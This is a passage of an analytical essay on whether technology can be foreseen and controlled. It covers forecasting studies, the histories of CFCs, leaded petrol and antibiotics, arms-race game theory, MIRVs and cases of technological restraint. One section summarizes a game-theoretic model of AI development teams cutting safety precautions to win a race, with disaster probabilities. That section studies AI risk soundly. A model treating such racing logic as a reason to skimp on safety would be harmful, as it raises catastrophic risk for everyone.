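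*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, gives reasons to doubt that much can be learned from such scores. Many old forecasts are too vague to check. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, but checking this requires deciding what counts as reliable. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. The foundation paid for a follow-up to the study by Fye and colleagues. The follow-up covered only long-range forecasts, and the foundation advised readers not to draw major conclusions from it. One forecast, made in 1975, described the antennas that American deep-space stations would have in 1985. The researchers marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

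### How people will use it

There is less evidence about forecasts of use. According to Kott and Perconti, a long-running project called TechCast asks experts when a technology will reach 30 per cent adoption in industrialized countries. Its ten-year forecasts have tended to miss by one to three years. That is impressive, though those who judged whether a technology had reached 30 per cent seem to have relied on expert opinion too. In medicine, *Case Studies On Forecasting For Innovative Technologies* (Lerner, Robertson and Goldstein, 2015) examined early forecasts of how much new treatments would cost and how widely they would spread. It found that frequent revision made the forecasts more accurate, as Collingridge would have expected.

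The most careful long-range study tested forecasts of who would acquire an existing technology. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. He also asked the 1997 group whether certain borders would change. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the answers after the 25 years had passed.

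They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and somebody who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise made no real difference there.

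Forecasters can easily score well when most of the events never happen, so it helps to look only at the events that did. The study's counts imply that, when a country went nuclear within the period in question, specialists had given this better than even odds 74 per cent of the time and other forecasters 41 per cent, leaving out forecasts of exactly 50 per cent. When a border changed, both groups had given it better than even odds only about a third of the time, so experts on borders missed most of the changes even though their average score looks respectable.

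Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The groups were small, the forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and the researchers chose slow-moving topics to give them a chance. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* suggests that the questions were easy or the forecasters unusually gifted, and probably both. Nuclear weapons were also more than forty years old by 1988, and their effects were well known. The results are encouraging for predicting which states will get a known weapon, but they provide little evidence about how well forecasters can predict the way people will use something new.

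### Why arrival is a poor guide to wider effects

The science-fiction writer Frederik Pohl once repeated a remark that a good science-fiction story should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam". The scoring studies leave out such effects. Kott and Perconti deliberately scored whether a technology was ready, rather than how widely armies had adopted it, because adoption depends on politics and on whether there is a war. This was a sensible way to study the arrival of technologies, but it excluded most of what determines their effects on society.

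An engineer can work out whether a car will run by studying that one car, but a traffic jam takes thousands of cars and, like the growth of suburbs, depends on decisions that other people have yet to make. People also respond to technologies in ways the makers don't expect. Seed companies in the 1990s knew that genetically modified crops would grow, but according to Rahwan and colleagues, the strength of public opposition surprised both the industry and policy-makers.

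In Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr points out that many inventions work before anybody knows why, which he thinks makes unexpected consequences likely. People can correctly forecast when a technology will arrive but misjudge its effects, because engineers can continue a trend in performance without the theory they would need to foresee a harm.

None of these studies scores a large set of forecasts about wider effects. The nearest is a much smaller study that Kott and Perconti cite, in which experts predicted in 1981 whether each of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen by 2011. The experts were right about 13. Most of the available evidence on forecasts of wider effects, which premise (2) is mainly about, therefore comes from the histories of particular technologies.

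### Merton's sources of surprise

Those histories should be read with some care, because an effect can surprise people for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. The sociologist Robert Merton discussed the sources of such surprises in a 1936 article on the unanticipated consequences of social action. Mica (2015), in *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, lists Merton's sources as ignorance, complexity, error, the "imperious immediacy of interests", basic values and predictions made in public.

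Ignorance, complexity and error are failures of knowledge, though people are sometimes to blame for them. Merton noted that finding things out takes time and energy, so people often have to act on what they already know. Error includes the habit of assuming that what worked last time will work again.

Merton used the phrase "immediacy of interests" for cases in which people want the immediate result so much that they don't consider other effects. A manufacturer with a profitable product, for example, may never order the test that would show it to be harmful. Basic values can have a similar effect, since people who think an act is their duty may not consider its consequences. Merton's example was Max Weber's theory that Protestants worked hard and spent little for religious reasons, and so built up the wealth that undermined their austerity.

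A public prediction can change the outcome it describes. Merton thought that Karl Marx's forecast of growing misery had helped to inspire workers to organize, and that their unions then slowed the process he had predicted. A researcher who scores warnings only by what happened will therefore mark down a forecaster whose warning people heeded.

Merton's list suggests sorting past harms into three groups. The first contains harms that nobody at the time knew enough to foresee. The second contains harms that people could have found but had a reason not to look for. In the third, somebody warned of the harm and others ignored the warning. Only the first group is clearly evidence that foresight is limited, although writers often cite all three.

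### CFCs, leaded petrol and antibiotics

Thomas Midgley, an American engineer at General Motors, led the work that produced both leaded petrol and the refrigerants known as chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. They are useful to compare because they share an inventor, a country and a decade, but what people knew about their dangers was very different. Antibiotics are a third case, in which one of the discoverers warned of the danger himself.

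| | CFCs | Leaded petrol | Antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the market | Early 1930s | 1923 | 1940s |
| Clear warning of the main harm | 1974 | By 1925 | 1945 |
| Early controls | American ban on most aerosol uses, 1978 | Brief halt in sales, 1925–26, then nothing major until the 1970s | British prescription rules, 1947 |
| Main reason for delay | Ignorance until 1974, then interest and weak coordination | Interest, helped by uncertainty about small doses | Weak coordination, with some interest |

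In the 1920s, refrigerators contained gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, and a leak could kill a family. In 1928, Thomas Midgley's team found a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) that was neither flammable nor toxic. He demonstrated this to other chemists in 1930 by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. CFCs were safe in the kitchen because they hardly react with anything, but this also lets them survive long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone.

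Even good evidence didn't make the danger of CFCs obvious. The British scientist James Lovelock, who first detected them across the Atlantic, wrote in 1973 that their presence there was no conceivable hazard. The following year Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would destroy ozone. Manufacturers disputed the theory and asked governments to wait for proof. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but in 1980 the European Community only capped its capacity to produce the two main CFCs and agreed to cut their use in aerosols by 30 per cent. Because CFCs released in one country damage ozone worldwide, each government had less reason to act alone.

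A second surprise came in 1985, when Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Earlier models had predicted a modest loss over many decades because they left out reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit CFCs. More than forty years of the delay in controlling CFCs was therefore due to ignorance, and about thirteen to resistance and poor coordination.

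Experts recognised the danger of leaded petrol much earlier than that of CFCs, although Mokyr writes that people "eventually" found it to be highly toxic. General Motors began selling the lead additive in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey, others hallucinated, and several cities and states banned the fuel. The US surgeon general called a conference in May 1925, where Alice Hamilton, a leading expert on industrial poisons, opposed the fuel. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had predicted that the poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly everybody would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. This was an unusually good forecast of the dilemma of control in a particular case, made 55 years before Collingridge's book.

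Defenders of the fuel could argue that, although everybody agreed a large dose of lead was dangerous, nobody had measured what small amounts in exhaust would do over a lifetime. A government committee examined 252 men over several months, found no good reason for a ban and recommended further study in case longer exposure proved harmful. Sales resumed in 1926. The government largely left the further study to the industry, which funded Robert Kehoe, the authority whose mistaken threshold Collingridge later criticized. Even though the committee had identified what needed investigating, this belongs mostly in the group of harms that people had a reason not to look for, because the companies paying for the research sold the product.

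In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that modern people carried far more lead than their ancestors had. American regulators began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution limits. The United States completed its ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

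Poor coordination between states explains very little of this. Mokyr observes that the harm from leaded petrol was local, so a country could fix it without waiting for others. General Motors also knew in the early 1920s that alcohol stopped engines from knocking, but nobody could patent ordinary alcohol.

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin in 1928, gave his warning much sooner after the drug came into use. In his Nobel lecture in December 1945, he said that it was easy to make microbes resistant in the laboratory by exposing them to too little penicillin to kill them, and that the same thing had occasionally happened in patients. He imagined a man who buys penicillin for a sore throat, takes too little and passes a resistant infection to his wife, who dies of it.

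Britain responded to this fear in 1947 by restricting penicillin to people with a prescription, but resistance spread anyway. Mary Barber, a bacteriologist at a London hospital, found that 14 per cent of the staphylococcus infections she tested in 1946 resisted penicillin, and 59 per cent in 1948. Fleming had foreseen resistance and one of its causes, people taking too little penicillin, but he said much less about doctors prescribing too much. In 1945 nobody knew that bacteria of different species could pass resistance genes to one another. Farmers soon began giving antibiotics to healthy animals to make them grow faster. A British committee recommended limits on this in 1969, Sweden banned it in 1986, and the European Union did not end it until 2006.

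Doctors knew about resistance from their own wards by the 1950s, so ignorance did not delay these controls much. The problem was that a patient gets the whole benefit of a course of antibiotics but bears only a tiny part of the harm from resistance, and the same is true of a farmer, a hospital or a country. Farmers and drug companies also had money at stake, but even a selfless doctor will prescribe antibiotics to a patient who might need them. Sweden's ban shows that a country can solve part of the problem alone, though it can't keep out resistant bacteria from elsewhere. Christopher Murray and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* (2022) that resistant infections directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019.

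### Early warnings and false alarms

The European Environment Agency collected many more such histories in two volumes, *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first, from 2001, contains fourteen case studies on subjects including asbestos, X-rays, overfishing and mad cow disease. The editors asked each chapter's author when the first credible warning came, what the authorities did or failed to do, what the consequences were and what others should learn. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported on the harmful dust from asbestos in 1898, and Britain banned the last common form of asbestos in 1999.

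The second volume, from 2013, added about twenty cases, including leaded petrol. It also addressed the complaint that the first volume had ignored false alarms. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner searched the literature and asked specialists for cases in which governments had supposedly regulated a danger that didn't exist, and found 88. After checking them against current evidence, they concluded that only four were false alarms: a maize disease epidemic expected in 1971, swine flu in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, and the supposed danger to consumers from irradiated food. In many of the others, the risk was real, scientists were still arguing about it, or no government had regulated it.

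False alarms can do harm. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and some developed a paralysing illness. But if Hansen and Tickner are right, critics of precaution have been careless with their examples of false alarms.

The 88 cases are not a fair sample of warnings, so they don't show that 84 out of 88 warnings come true, or anything close to that. Somebody had already complained about each case, and Hansen and Tickner also required that a government had acted. A false warning that everybody sensibly ignored therefore doesn't count as a false alarm, although such warnings make it hard to pick out the true ones. Cases where scientists are still arguing may turn out either way.

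The main case studies have a similar problem. The editors mostly chose technologies already known to have done harm, and the contributors then looked back for the first warning. If people issued 1,000 warnings about new products and 30 proved right, a historian who started from the 30 harms would find an early warning every time. The historian might conclude that the authorities were foolish, even though officials at the time had to deal with all 1,000 warnings without knowing which would prove right. Neither volume can therefore show how often warnings prove right.

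The volumes are much better evidence for the more limited claim that many harms were not beyond all foresight. One credible warning before a harm became widespread is enough to show this, however many other warnings there were. The European Environment Agency documents such warnings for many harms, including several that people commonly describe as surprises.

### How much of premise (2) survives

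Premise (2) is true as stated. People failed to foresee what CFCs would do to ozone, and failed again to foresee the Antarctic losses. Nobody in 1900 could have predicted smog from car exhaust. By Popper's argument, there will very likely be more such cases as long as science keeps discovering things.

But much of the usual evidence for the premise doesn't support it. People with relevant expertise gave specific warnings about leaded petrol, asbestos and antibiotic resistance decades before governments did much about them. Nobody has counted how many harms were foreseen in a fair sample of technologies, so these cases don't show that most were. Warnings can also be incomplete. Henderson predicted both the harm from lead and why people would be slow to notice it, while Fleming predicted resistance but missed some of the main ways it would spread. A government could have acted on either warning,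 but it would have got more of the details right with Henderson's.

The evidence therefore supports the view that people sometimes can't foresee a serious harm when a technology enters use, and often can't foresee its size or exact causes. This refutes any claim that all of a technology's effects can be predicted, but it doesn't show that a lack of foresight is usually what prevents people from controlling technology.

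A pessimist may concede that people foresaw the harm in these cases, since a society that ignores a good warning controls its technology no better than one that receives none. Henderson's correct warning about lead in 1925 didn't protect children who breathed it in 1960. But the pessimist then has to explain why people didn't act on what they knew. The explanation in premise (3) is rivalry, which fits antibiotics fairly well and CFCs after 1974 to some extent. It doesn't fit leaded petrol in America, where the government faced no foreign rival on the matter and left the research to the companies selling the fuel.

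## Whether competition forces adoption before rules exist

A government can foresee a harm and still let it happen because it fears falling behind a rival. According to premise (3), this is what normally happens. Whether competitors can avoid it depends on what each wants and what each believes about the others.

### Two games that look alike

Suppose two states, A and B, could each build a new weapon. In the tables below, each state ranks the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's number first.

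| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A builds | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by building, whether or not B builds. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B builds. B is in the same position, so both build and get 2, though each would get 3 if neither built. The stag hunt is named after a story of Rousseau's in which hunters catch a stag only if everyone stays in position, and one who chases a rabbit spoils the hunt for the rest. In this game, A's favourite outcome is that nobody builds, and it builds only if it expects B to.

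Suppose the numbers are amounts, and p is A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. In the stag hunt, holding back is worth 4p + (1 − p) and building is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so A holds back if p is more than a half. In the prisoner's dilemma, building is worth 1 more than holding back whatever p is. States in a stag hunt therefore need assurance, such as satellite photographs that show each what the other is doing. Assurance doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back still does better by building. Those states need enforcement, in this case a penalty of more than 1 for whoever builds.

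*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), argued that the fear of being the only one to hold back is the main obstacle to cooperation. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. In the stag hunt above, if the payoff for holding back alone rises from 1 to 1.5, A needs to be only a third sure that B will hold back, instead of half sure. Jervis adds that a prisoner's dilemma becomes more like a stag hunt when the same states expect to keep playing it indefinitely.

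People often assume, without checking, that a race is a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis complained in *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation* that scholars who use game theory take preferences as given and don't ask how common prisoner's dilemmas are. Officials make the same mistake. In 1903 a British army memorandum discussed whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, before Russia did. It favoured building, and compared the outcomes if Britain built alone, Russia built alone or both built, but not if neither did.

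### Arming for safety

Even states that all want peace can end up in a race, because many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. This is the security dilemma. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. (By contrast, a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms nobody except burglars.)

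Jervis thought two things determine how severe the dilemma is. One is whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. If defenders do, a state can answer its neighbour's new weapons with a smaller increase of its own, the neighbour then has even less to answer, and the build-up gradually stops. The other is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Forts keep an army out but can't be used to invade, so a state that relies on them shows its neighbours that it isn't planning an attack.

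The security dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and offensive weapons can't be told apart from defensive ones. Europe before 1914 resembled this, partly because its leaders had misjudged the technology. They remembered Bismarck's quick victories and expected whoever moved first to win. But trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory.

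It is often hard to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the wars, said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Tanks led the German attack on France in 1940, but a well-placed reserve of French tanks would have been the best way to stop it. With nuclear weapons, the usual labels are reversed. Two states are fairly safe if each can still destroy the other after being attacked, so a shield over one side's cities is threatening because it would let that side strike without fearing retaliation. Missiles on submarines are reassuring. When Jervis was writing, they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, so they were useful mainly for retaliation.

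### A model of cutting corners

In the two games a state either builds or holds back. Competitors who have all decided to build can still choose how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this choice for teams racing to build the first AI, though they say it applies to other races with a large prize for the winner. The model has five parts:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and μ.
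2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first.
4. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

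The number μ measures how much capability counts. When it is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams have chosen the same safety level s, and one considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than letting a rival win. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut makes disaster more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain and loss are equal, at s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

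Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. When μ is 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
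| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More enmity between teams always makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Surprisingly, knowing about rivals' progress is also dangerous. A leader who learns that the second team is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead, whereas a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting safety would decide who wins.

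There are two exceptions. Extra teams can reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. With enmity at 0.5 and μ, the importance of capability, at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. When enmity and μ are both low, teams that know everybody's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

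In Armstrong and colleagues' model, five teams that are bitter enemies and know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities face something like a prisoner's dilemma. Each has an 8 per cent chance of succeeding, but would have a 20 per cent chance if they all took full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams and favouring lines of research in which recklessness gains little. They note that secrecy lowers the risk in most versions of the model but also makes trust harder to build.

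These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The model assumes every team races, so it can show how competition affects the care teams take in developing a technology, but not whether competition forces people to adopt it. It also assumes that there is one prize, and that precautions make a disaster less likely if a team wins but only slow the team down during the race. A commenter on the LessWrong page *ai arms race* objected that teams may need some safety for their systems to work in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. Either change could keep safety above some minimum. Even without that minimum, competition doesn't always produce recklessness in the model, since two bitter rivals who know nothing take full precautions whenever μ is at least 2.

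### What a lead is worth

Winning may also be worth less than the competitors think. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, that military superiority is not the same as security. A superior force may deter attacks but not accidents. Other countries almost always acquire a new technology soon after the first country does, and they may spend less on safety. A country that leads in engineering viruses could therefore end up in more danger from a leak in another country.

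Danzig expects the American armed forces to lose control of some of the complex systems they create, and he sees little and declining benefit in keeping a person involved in every operation. He still accepts the reasons for seeking superiority. He advises planning for accidents, designing systems that fail less badly, and working with opponents on shared controls, accident reports and emergency plans.

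If Danzig is right, leaders who think they are in a prisoner's dilemma may overestimate what they would gain by building alone. In the first table, lowering that payoff from 4 to 2.5 turns the game into a stag hunt, in which each side would hold back if assured that the other would too. But Danzig also says that nobody can reliably estimate these risks, which makes it hard to persuade a general that the payoff is that low.

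### Slow law and rivalry

Rules can lag behind technology even without competition. Technology Liberation Front calls Larry Downes's 2009 account of this pacing problem the best one. Downes wrote that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Technology Liberation Front attributes the problem to inventors combining existing technologies with ever more powerful computers, citizens quickly getting used to new tools and expecting better ones, and governments becoming worse at adapting. None of these causes is rivalry, so a country with no competitors could have the same problem.

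Downes's contrast is also a little too simple, because a law needn't change as often as the technology it governs. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour applies equally well to next year's cars, though a rule that names a particular product goes out of date much sooner.

In *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies*, Klare (2020) observes that armed forces have very often used new technologies before societies could weigh the risks. He says efforts at control came after Germany used poison gas in the First World War and after the United States used atomic bombs in the Second. He blames the delay in controlling today's military technologies partly on their unfamiliarity and partly on hostility between the great powers.

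To distinguish the effects of slow lawmaking from those of competition, one can ask whether a faster legislature or the absence of a rival would have changed the outcome. Wealthy motorists in Victoria delayed the state's motor-car law for five years, and no foreign power was involved. With poison gas, by contrast, governments acted early, agreeing at The Hague in 1899 not to use shells designed to spread it, but the agreement did not hold during the First World War.

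The causes also need different remedies, because fixing one doesn't fix the other. A parliament that is too slow can let an expert agency write and revise the detailed rules, while a treaty may restrain a rival abroad.

### Missiles with many warheads

The effects of rivalry and slow lawmaking are unusually easy to separate for multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), nuclear warheads that travel on a single missile and then separate to hit different targets. According to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), President Johnson authorized the American programme in January 1965. Its supporters saw MIRVs as a cheap way to add firepower and as insurance against Soviet missile defences, which they could overwhelm.

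MIRVs make striking first more attractive. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy each silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker could fire all its missiles and destroy only half of the enemy's. With three per missile, 667 missiles could destroy all of the enemy's, leaving 333 in reserve. In a crisis, both sides would then have a reason to fire first.

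American officials saw the danger early. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and the State Department opposed the MIRV programme because they thought it would force the Soviet Union to develop MIRVs too. In January 1967 State Department experts proposed a ban on testing new weapons, which would have covered MIRVs. A year later McNamara warned that accurate MIRVs on the Soviet Union's heavy SS-9 missiles could destroy America's Minuteman missiles in their silos.

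Each side could have verified a ban only until the other finished its flight tests. The tests could be detected from a distance, but once testing ended, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile carried. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who led the American armed forces, insisted on inspectors even though the Soviet Union would not accept them on its territory. The first American test took place on 16 August 1968. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia later that month prevented the arms talks planned for the autumn.

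Warnings increased after Richard Nixon became president in January 1969. In April, Senator Edward Brooke urged him to propose an immediate halt to testing. In June, 45 members of Congress warned that the nuclear genie would soon be out of the bottle. Gerard Smith, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted both countries to "stop where we are", with no MIRVs and no missile defences. His agency calculated that 400 Soviet SS-9s might one day launch 3,200 accurate warheads at the American Minuteman force. Even some staff of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, came to support Smith. The Joint Chiefs objected that a halt meant trusting an unpredictable adversary.

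Nixon forbade Smith to make the proposal. He and Kissinger wanted to regain the nuclear superiority that the United States had lost during the 1960s. In 1970, to placate Congress, they offered to ban MIRVs if inspectors could visit Soviet sites, a condition they knew Moscow would refuse. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) adds that they also demanded the dismantling of early-warning radars. The United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970.

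The Soviet Union was well behind on MIRVs. History News Network's *The Appalling Story of the Nixon Administration's Decision to Bully the CIA* recounts that Richard Helms, the agency's director, told the White House for most of 1969 that the Soviets had not tested MIRVs, until the White House pushed him into watering down his estimates. The Soviets had tested only a simpler missile, whose several warheads could not be aimed at separate targets. A declassified American paper at the National Security Archive judged that Soviet tests had not gone far enough to make a test ban impractical, though the Defense Department disagreed.

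The SALT I agreement of May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit warheads. It allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based missiles and the United States 1,054. The United States still led in warheads because of its MIRVs, with about 5,900 to the Soviets' 3,700, counting missiles on submarines as well. Smith had warned in 1969 that if an agreement leaves weapons out, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Kissinger assured senators that the American lead in warheads would last as long as the agreement, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. The Soviets began deploying them in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to their land-based missiles.

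In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more thoughtfully. Arms Control Wonk finds this a bit disingenuous, because Kissinger had sent Nixon a memorandum in July 1970 explaining that American missiles would become vulnerable once the Soviets also put multiple, independently targeted warheads (MIRVs) on their missiles. By 1983 he wanted to eliminate multiple warheads. The United States did not withdraw its last ten-warhead Peacekeeper missiles until 2005, according to *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

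More than three years before the first deployment, officials had proposed a ban and had evidence that satellites could monitor it, so neither a lack of foresight nor slow law explains this outcome. Coordination failed, but the case doesn't quite fit the prisoner's dilemma. Smith ranked the outcomes as in a stag hunt, with a joint ban first. Kissinger expected the United States to stay ahead even after the Soviets caught on, and someone who believes that may prefer a race to a joint ban. If he did, neither assurance nor enforcement would have satisfied him, because his aim was to win. He was wrong about how quickly the Soviets would catch up, although experts in his own government had told him what would follow.

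A ban may also have been impossible. Kieninger says nobody knows whether the Soviets would have accepted Smith's proposal. Nixon could have found out by letting Smith make the proposal.

### Rivals who were behind, and leads that were worth little

The United States had already raced against a rival that was behind. In the late 1950s, many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, American intelligence estimated that it had between 10 and 25 long-range missile launchers. The United States went on to deploy more than 1,000 land-based missiles.

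American scientists began work on the atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near doing so, yet the Manhattan Project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but nearly everyone else stayed.

These cases count against the claim that competition forces anyone to rush, since the Americans could have gone more slowly without falling behind. But they didn't know that in 1958, and people will race if they believe a rival is close. We can therefore learn more from these cases about how much rivals actually gain by going first than about how governments behave.

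The events of 1958 and 1969 complicate the finding that knowledge of rivals' capabilities is dangerous. In the race model, a team that can see every team's capability takes full precautions if its lead is at least as large as its enmity. Better intelligence in 1958 might have calmed the Americans in the same way. In 1969, however, Nixon had good evidence of an American lead and used it as a reason to press on.

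First movers often gain little. Britain's Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers in 1952. The authorities grounded it in 1954 after a series of crashes, and Boeing later dominated the market with a newer aircraft. In 1993 the marketing researchers Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis reported that almost half of the companies that pioneered a product had failed. The early market leaders, which had much more lasting success, entered on average 13 years after the pioneers. A company that waits can learn from the pioneer's mistakes and may face better rules by the time it starts selling.

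Some technological leads matter enormously, as Japan discovered when Perry's steamships arrived. Under Dafoe's mechanism, those who fall behind in such technologies suffer, but a state that can survive being second faces much less pressure. According to Krepon's *Why MIRV?*, China began putting MIRVs on its missiles about three decades after it could have. It had apparently judged that far fewer warheads were enough to deter an attack.

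## What past bans and restraint show

People who think societies can control technology have collected many cases in which someone held back from a technology within reach, such as China's long delay with MIRVs. Those who disagree cite mostly failed bans. Neither set of cases proves much without criteria for which cases should count.

A technology that people went without counts against the claim that control is infeasible only if it passes four tests:

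1. It was feasible. Nobody deserves credit for not building a perpetual-motion machine.
2. Somebody who could have built it wanted what it offered.
3. Nothing else did the job nearly as well.
4. People held back for longer than a short delay.

The American nuclear-powered bomber fails the third test. Engineers worked on it for about fifteen years before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. The air force wanted it, and it may have been feasible, but by then long-range missiles could do much the same job. The fourth test has no natural threshold, though ten years seems a reasonable minimum.

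A failed ban is evidence about whether bans work only if somebody seriously tried to enforce it. Sandberg mentions the many bills in the US Congress to outlaw the phonograph and the video recorder. These bills failed or became taxes on recording media. Legislators had decided against a ban, so these cases don't show whether one would have worked.

### Why the record is hard to read

Matthijs Maas surveyed cases of technological restraint in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He thinks the surviving evidence makes people too pessimistic about restraint. Dangerous weapons that get built and treaties that collapse become famous, while weapons that nobody builds get little attention. Most people have heard of the hydrogen bomb, but far fewer know that Edward Teller, one of its designers, planned a ten-gigaton bomb that was never built. It would have been about 670,000 times as powerful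 as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Some abandoned projects left no public record. When historians do find one, they may assume that it could never have worked, because otherwise the state would have raced to build it.

Lists of abandoned technologies can also make restraint look more common than it is. Inventors and armed forces propose many things that would never work, so any such list will include many projects that had no chance of succeeding. The people who compiled these lists were also looking for cases of restraint, and didn't count the technologies that alarmed people but went ahead anyway. Their lists therefore can't show how often restraint succeeds.

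### Collections of cases

Maas's list is long and very mixed. English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Weavers did without the flying shuttle, a simple device for passing thread across a loom, for about five thousand years before 1733, apparently because nobody thought of it. Nobody decided in either case that society should go without the machine. Other entries involve real decisions that had little to do with danger. France, for example, abandoned its hovertrains because of conflicts of interest within the country's elite.

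Fewer cases bear directly on the argument. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons. States also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had begun or considered. Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to establish and finds only a few cases in which risk, treaty commitments, reputation or public pressure clearly mattered. Some of those are doubtful. For example, he credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, but American forces stopped seeding clouds over Indochina in 1972, five years before governments signed the relevant treaty.

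The research group AI Impacts uses a narrower definition, closer to the four tests. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, an actor resists a temptation when it could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not have affected it directly. This excludes bombers that governments cancelled to save money. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, drew lessons from three finished case studies on nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment.

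Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value that countries are forgoing at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Most of that benefit is still in the future, though, and a country that acted alone would get only a share of it and probably most of the blame if the rains failed somewhere else. A country that held back also wouldn't fall behind a rival that went ahead, since the rival would be cooling the planet for everyone. Geoengineering is therefore better evidence that people can forgo a large benefit than that they can resist competitive pressure.

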